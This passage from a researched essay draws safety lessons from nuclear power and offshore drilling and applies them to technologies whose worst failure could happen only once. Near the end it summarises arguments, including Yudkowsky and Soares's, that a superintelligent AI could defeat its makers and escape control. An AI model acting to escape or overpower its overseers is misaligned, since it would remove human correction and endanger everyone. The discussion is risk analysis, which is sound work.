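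Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected in a 2017 reply that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. The omission is serious because delay, which adds interest, was one of the main ways new rules raised costs. In 2020, an MIT team led by Philip Eash-Gates traced the rise in the cost of a standard American plant from 1976 to 1987 item by item. Most of it came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision, and the team linked roughly 30% to safety requirements. Assigning indirect costs to a cause takes judgement, since an engineer's extra hours may result from a new rule, a poor drawing or both.

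These studies suggest that the new rules made unfinished reactors considerably more expensive, but they do not support blaming the rules for a fourfold increase. High interest rates, inexperienced builders and much slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had forecast were also major causes.

Owners of finished plants suffered as well. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treated the Three Mile Island accident as a natural experiment, in which a sudden and lasting change in regulation hit plants that were already running. The Nation quotes their finding that owners of existing plants lost over 90% of the profits they could have expected from running them. That figure includes the effects of both tighter NRC safety rules and state price regulators becoming less willing to let utilities charge customers for operating costs, so part of the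 owners' loss was a gain to customers.

### Deaths from reactors that did not run

The largest estimates of harm concern decisions to close reactors or not to build them. Those decisions followed from a loss of public trust after an accident and were not part of the reforms to training, equipment or inspection. These estimates therefore support spending money to prevent accidents, as well as not closing plants in a panic after one.

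Japan replaced most of its nuclear electricity with imported fossil fuels after Fukushima, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), studied deaths in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600. They compared the 1,280 deaths with 1,232 from the evacuation and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. Fukushima Prefecture's count of deaths from the hardships after the disaster is now over 2,300, so that conclusion holds only if the effect extended well beyond the 21 cities.

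The study's main assumption is that winter deaths in different regions would have followed the same course if prices had risen equally. But fuel prices on world markets were also high in those years, and the government was urging people to save electricity, more strongly in some regions than in others. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns themselves increased deaths, mainly because people used less air conditioning on very hot days. It attributed most of the electricity savings to the campaigns rather than to prices. This weakens Neidell and colleagues' explanation but strengthens the case that the shutdown caused deaths.

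Closing the reactors also removed the risk of another accident, which those death estimates leave out. About 50 reactors running for four years would have added 200 reactor-years. At the world's average of one accident in 6,700 reactor-years, that means 0.03 expected accidents. If each accident caused 2,300 deaths, the shutdown prevented about 70 deaths on average. Using Japan's own record of one accident in about 1,560 reactor-years, by Rose and Sweeting's count, the figure is about 300. Both are well below 1,280. On deaths alone, closing every plant for years was probably a mistake, but the government also had to consider the enormous cost of another contaminated region, and it had little reason to trust its old regulator's assurances.

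The economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang found in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that the construction of new reactors slowed sharply after Chernobyl, especially in democracies, and that countries burned more fossil fuel as a result. They estimated that the extra air pollution led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

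This calculation assumes that countries would have kept building reactors at roughly the earlier pace if Chernobyl had not happened. That is hard to accept for the United States. American utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978, according to Ellis's slides, and no more before Chernobyl. High costs, weak demand and Three Mile Island had already ended the boom.

The American figure also looks too high beside estimated deaths from coal pollution. Henneman and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2023 that pollution from all American coal plants killed about 460,000 people over 65 between 1999 and 2020. If each of them lost ten years of life, the total is under 5 million years, a thirtieth of the loss that Makarin and colleagues attribute to the missing reactors alone. The Makarin study covers a longer period and people of all ages, but those differences are unlikely to explain so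 large a gap. Even a small fraction of its worldwide estimate would exceed the harm from radiation at Chernobyl, where several thousand long-run deaths amount to perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 years of life.

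## What carries over to technologies whose worst failure may happen only once

The nuclear power industry learned from its accidents under fairly favourable conditions. Enough people and evidence survived each one for investigators to work out what had happened. Hundreds of similar reactors were still running, so their owners could use the findings. Lesser failures had often started in the same way as the worst ones, so engineers could learn from them between disasters. And an accident at one owner's plant hurt all the others, so owners had a reason to share what they knew.

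Other technologies may lack some of these conditions. An engineered virus could spread before anyone had studied it, and a country may build only one dam of a particular kind. The nuclear industry's tools don't all depend on the same conditions, so some still work when others don't.

| Missing condition | Tools that stop working | Tools that still work |
|---|---|---|
| People survive the failure and can study it | Inquiries, accident counts | Near-miss reports, calculation, inspection |
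| Many similar installations remain | Fixes and comparisons across a fleet | Tests of parts, design reviews, reports of faults at the one installation |
| Lesser failures share causes with the worst one | Near-miss scores | Calculation, fresh studies of hazards, limits on the size of a trial |
| Every owner suffers from any owner's failure | Peer pressure | Licences, inspections and liability set by law |

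### Removing the conditions one at a time

A technology that has never had an accident may still be dangerous. A clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 divided by the number of trials, but after 50 years that limit is still 6% a year. Researchers disagree about whether even this limit holds for a failure that would kill everyone. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that survivors always look back on a past without extinction, however dangerous it was. Teruji Thomas replied in 2024 that long survival is still evidence of low risk. The dispute hardly matters for a new technology, because its record is too short to be reassuring either way.

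If there were no other installations to fix, an inquiry could still find the causes of a failure, but its findings would help only the people who built the next one. The portable equipment that American plants acquired after Fukushima was valuable because there were about a hundred reactors to protect.

Near-miss reports depend on a link between small failures and large ones, which a simple sum makes clearer:

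rate of disasters = (rate of near misses × chance that each becomes a disaster) + rate of disasters that no near miss precedes

Suppose a technology has ten near misses a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster, and that disasters without warning happen once in 500 years. On average, there would be three disasters every 1,000 years, one from a near miss and two without warning. Preventing nine-tenths of the near misses would reduce that total by only 30%. The flood at Fukushima was mostly the kind of disaster that comes without warning.

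Tracking the wrong small failures can badly mislead a company about its risk of a large accident, as the oil company BP shows. *Changing Business as Usual*, the chapter by the commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, quotes BP's boast that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. But an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and its Macondo well blew out in 2010. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Industry Management of Offshore Drilling* (2012) explains that large accidents mostly have different causes from the slips and falls that ordinary workplace safety programmes try to prevent.

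Better warnings of the Macondo blowout were available. Companies in the Gulf of Mexico had reported 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009. In August 2009 a cement seal failed in a well off Australia, and oil leaked for more than two months. Halliburton had done the cementing there, and eight months later it cemented Macondo, where the cement failed too. Oil companies had near misses that resembled the disaster, but they had no system like the NRC's for scoring them and sending the lessons to everyone else.

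If owners do not suffer from one another's accidents, they have little reason to inspect one another. The law can give them some shared interest, as the Price-Anderson Act does for the owners of large American reactors.

### Questions that experiments cannot settle

Some nuclear physicists recognised the limits of learning from experience before any large commercial reactor had melted down. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask in scientific terms but science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether 150 millirem of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, as results at high doses suggest. Testing this directly at the usual level of confidence would take about 8 billion mice.

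Weinberg put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident in the same class. Analysts had calculated it at around 1 in 10 million per reactor-year. Checking that directly would require running perhaps 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with only one accident expected in that time. He also distrusted the calculations because nobody could prove that they included every way a reactor might fail.

He thought engineers often faced this difficulty. Jet engine makers can build a full-size prototype and correct its faults before selling any engines, but nobody builds a full-size prototype of a dam like the Aswan. Waiting for faults to appear would also make little sense for a structure meant to last a century.

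A letter in reply, also called *Science and Trans-Science*, separated questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. For example, in 1980 few people could have said whether inserting an RBMK's control rods might strengthen the reaction, but engineers could measure this and did in 1983. The total chance of a meltdown is much closer to a question that no practical experiment will settle.

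Weinberg wanted scientists to answer every part of a dispute that they could, then leave the rest to hearings where opposing experts faced cross-examination. According to a National Academies volume, he later suggested using probabilistic risk assessment for rare events, despite his doubts about it.

*Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (Häfele 1973) discusses a calculation by two critics of the American radiation limit, which was then 170 millirem a year. With the round numbers used by Wolf Häfele, who had led West Germany's work on fast breeder reactors, that dose would cause about 4,000 extra cancers if 200 million people all received it. The same arithmetic gives 120 at the newer limit of 5 millirem. Both figures extrapolate from doses of about 50 rem to doses about 300 times smaller for the old limit and 10,000 times smaller for the new one, where nobody could check the results.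 Häfele called this kind of risk hypothetical, and thought the arguments about it were so heated because nothing could ever resolve them.

His remedy was "embedding", or comparing a risk with the ordinary conditions of life. Natural radiation averaged about 120 millirem a year, and moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains could add 50, so he considered 5 millirem small. Embedding works quite well for routine radiation, because instruments can measure the dose even if nobody can measure its effects. It works much less well for a catastrophic accident, because nobody knows how likely one is.

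Calculation can sometimes rule out a disaster without any experience of it. In 1942 physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether its heat could start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They worked out that the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. The conclusion followed from a few physical laws, so they did not need to list everything that might break.

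But experts of the same standing got another fusion calculation badly wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium in the fuel. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations to warn against staking humanity's future on one piece of theory.

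Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg had shown in 2010 how to allow for such mistakes:

P(disaster) = P(calculation is sound) × P(disaster if it is sound) + P(calculation is flawed) × P(disaster if it is flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance is about 1 in a million. Making the calculated figure smaller would barely change the overall chance. Checking the argument by an independent method would help much more. Analysts outside the Soviet Union did this when they tried to reproduce the official account of Chernobyl.

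### Trial and error when an error could be final

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demanding proof of safety in advance was itself dangerous. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he defended trial and error against "trial without error", his name for the rule that nobody may try anything without proof that it is harmless. He argued that people who must know every outcome before they act cannot act at all, so they give up the benefits of new technology, including the safety that wealth and knowledge bring, and never discover dangers nobody predicted.

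Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing particular dangers in advance, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. He accepted anticipation where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, he expected them to spend heavily on the wrong dangers and have less left for the ones that occurred.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that nuclear power was unsuitable for trial and error, which requires errors to be small and people to notice them in time to correct them. Three Mile Island met both requirements fairly well. Chernobyl was a large error, but engineers corrected the remaining RBMK reactors afterwards. Trial and error therefore worked better for nuclear power than Goodin feared, although the accidents did great harm to the people who lost their homes.

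Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* dealt with dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. He wrote that trial and error would not work for such dangers because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." He added that people could not necessarily rely on institutions that had grown out of experience with other kinds of risk. This is a challenge to anyone who would copy the nuclear industry, since INPO, WANO and much of the NRC's present system were created after accidents. Bostrom wanted people to foresee new threats and take costly preventive action before any disaster occurred.

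Wildavsky died in 1993 and never answered Bostrom. Bostrom is plainly right about a failure that leaves nobody to correct it, because resilience requires survivors. But even a technology that could end in such a failure will usually produce many smaller ones first. His argument doesn't rule out learning from those by trial and error, which can help if their causes are similar to those of the final failure.

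Wildavsky's objection also partly applies to Bostrom, because Weinberg had shown how poorly people foresee rare events. If a vague possibility of extinction were enough to stop a project, critics could stop almost anything. It is more reasonable to ask for a specific way a failure could become final, as the physicists had when they worried about igniting the atmosphere. If there is such a way, the case for going ahead should have to be far stronger than it would be if people could recover from the failure. Delay can kill people too, as the estimates of deaths from coal pollution show, but a society can usually resume a project that it postponed by mistake.

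### The oil industry's attempt to copy INPO

Oil drilling is an easier test than a technology that could cause human extinction, because the industry could survive its disaster and study it. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well, and the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded and later sank. Eleven people died, and millions of barrels of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico over the following months.

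The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster wanted oil companies to found a safety institute modelled on INPO. The institute's staff and experts on loan from the industry would audit each company, and chief executives would have to support the audits. Companies would share their findings and might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. *Changing Business as Usual* said the institute must be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the industry's technical standards and lobbied against regulation. One industry representative told the commission that these standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every company could already meet.

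There was good reason to think companies could do better. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. The government also had unusually strong leverage, because it owned the offshore oil and could make membership of the institute a condition of drilling.

The commission foresaw several obstacles. Drilling rigs move between sites and use changing technology, whereas nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs. Michael Bromwich, the government's chief offshore regulator, warned that companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see confidential equipment. Executives also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims of collusion.

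In 2011 the offshore oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside API. By May 2016 its members were 14 operating companies, 6 drilling contractors and 10 suppliers, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*. WorkBoat's *Report offshore safety culture reform must go further* counted about 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors working in the Gulf. INPO had only 26 utilities to deal with in 2011, and all of them were members.

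*Beyond Compliance* recommended making the centre independent and requiring every offshore company to join. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), the centre's director replied, "We'd love for everybody to be a member", and said non-members could already use its work. The centre later cut its fees, which attracted smaller companies. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) found that members accounted for about 60% of offshore production, but the centre was still part of API and membership was still voluntary. World Oil (2022) put members' share of hours worked at about 75%.

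The centre does useful work by writing guidance, collecting safety figures from its members and accrediting the firms that audit companies' safety management. Being part of API saves it the cost of running its own offices, and it belongs to API's technical side, separate from the lobbyists. But it puts much less pressure on companies than INPO does, where a chief executive has to explain a bad grade to the heads of every other company.

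Legally binding reforms reached more of the industry. The government created a separate safety regulator and required operators to have safety management systems. These rules still leave a large gap, because the regulator cannot directly require such systems of contractors, who do at least 80% of the work offshore. At Macondo, the operator and its contractors had failed to tell one another about important risks.

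Companies have also been slow to share near misses. SafeOCS, a confidential reporting scheme, now receives data from companies responsible for 92% of production, but it took more than a decade to reach that share. Companies fear that lawyers will use their reports against them in court. Workers rarely report to the scheme directly, whereas a similar American scheme for aviation receives about 100,000 reports a year. The law protects people who report mistakes in aviation from punishment, unless they have committed a crime, but offshore workers have no such protection.

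Companies also prepared for a repeat of the same accident. They built equipment that could cap a leaking deepwater well, which was better than the improvised attempts of 2010. But the commission pointed out that the systems planned at the time could not have dealt with a rig that had collapsed on top of its well, as happened in Mexican waters in 1979. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, the government and industry had similarly made tankers safer without applying the lessons to drilling.

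Thirteen years after Deepwater Horizon, the National Academies judged in their *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) that the offshore oil industry was managing the risk of another such disaster better than before, but found the industry's data too immature to estimate that risk numerically. According to the National Academies' *A Model for Assessing Industry Risk Profile* (2023), the committee had to rely on its members' judgement, and the major trade associations declined to meet it. The committee rated the industry 2 on a five-point scale, or "concerning", both for having a shared definition of safety culture and for measuring it.

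### Why INPO is hard to copy

James Ellis, who used to run INPO, gave a talk in 2015 on why self-regulation works in nuclear power and why nobody can replicate it. He listed four differences from other industries: a single event had transformed nuclear power, utilities served separate regions and competed little, their technology was essentially identical, and they had no trade secrets to protect. He also credited a strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made INPO membership compulsory in practice. Hospitals, refineries and oil companies had all explored similar self-regulation.

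The oil industry had its transforming event in 2010 but lacked the other three advantages. This supports Ellis's view, though it doesn't show which of them mattered most. Competition doesn't seem to prevent companies from sharing safety information, since airlines compete fiercely for passengers, yet virtually all American carriers pool sensitive safety data for analysis. The aviation regulator has promised not to use that data to punish them as long as they study it for hazards. Airlines also fly similar aircraft, so they can often learn from each other's near misses.

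A government can therefore supply some of what Ellis found missing. It can require membership, protect people who report mistakes and clarify what antitrust law allows. It cannot easily enable companies with very different technology to judge one another, and a law that forces them to join will not make their chief executives care about a bad grade. The American oil industry's experience does not show how much compulsion could achieve, because the government did not make membership a condition of drilling.

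### Comparisons between nuclear power and AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use Chernobyl to argue that reactors are hard to control because their reactions are very fast and feed on themselves, the margin for error is narrow, and there are many complications. They expect superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, to share these features. They add that engineers understood reactors much better than anyone understands AI, and that nobody would survive an AI failure to correct it. In their view, developers could test weaker systems first, but the only test that really counts would come once AI could kill everyone.

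The book's description fits the RBMK better than most other reactors, whose designers had already removed much of the danger by making boiling weaken the reaction. Chernobyl was also less of a surprise than the comparison may suggest, since the accident at Leningrad and the tests at Ignalina had given warning. Those warnings did not prevent the accident, which supports the book's doubt that people will act on warnings in time.

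Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, objected that its argument assumes a sudden leap in AI's abilities and that the book does little to defend this assumption. If abilities grow gradually, lesser failures may resemble the worst one closely enough for people to learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the resemblance will be close enough, because an AI that could defeat its makers would have options that weaker systems never had. The disagreement over near misses is the same one, and the nuclear record cannot settle it, because reactors do not behave differently depending on whether they could escape control.

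Other researchers have borrowed the nuclear industry's method of calculating risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, proposes that assessors work systematically through an AI system's abilities and trace how each might lead to harm in society. They would then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and record their reasons. This should expose hidden assumptions and gaps, much as the Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks. Reactor analysts can look up how often a pump fails to start, but AI assessors have few comparable failure rates, so their estimates depend much more on judgement.

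*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, says AI companies should set explicit limits on acceptable risk, as other dangerous industries do. But because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, it advises companies to base their decisions mainly on what a system can do, which they can test more directly. The NRC's commissioners took a similar position on Rasmussen's study in 1979, when they stopped relying on its overall risk figure but kept the method.
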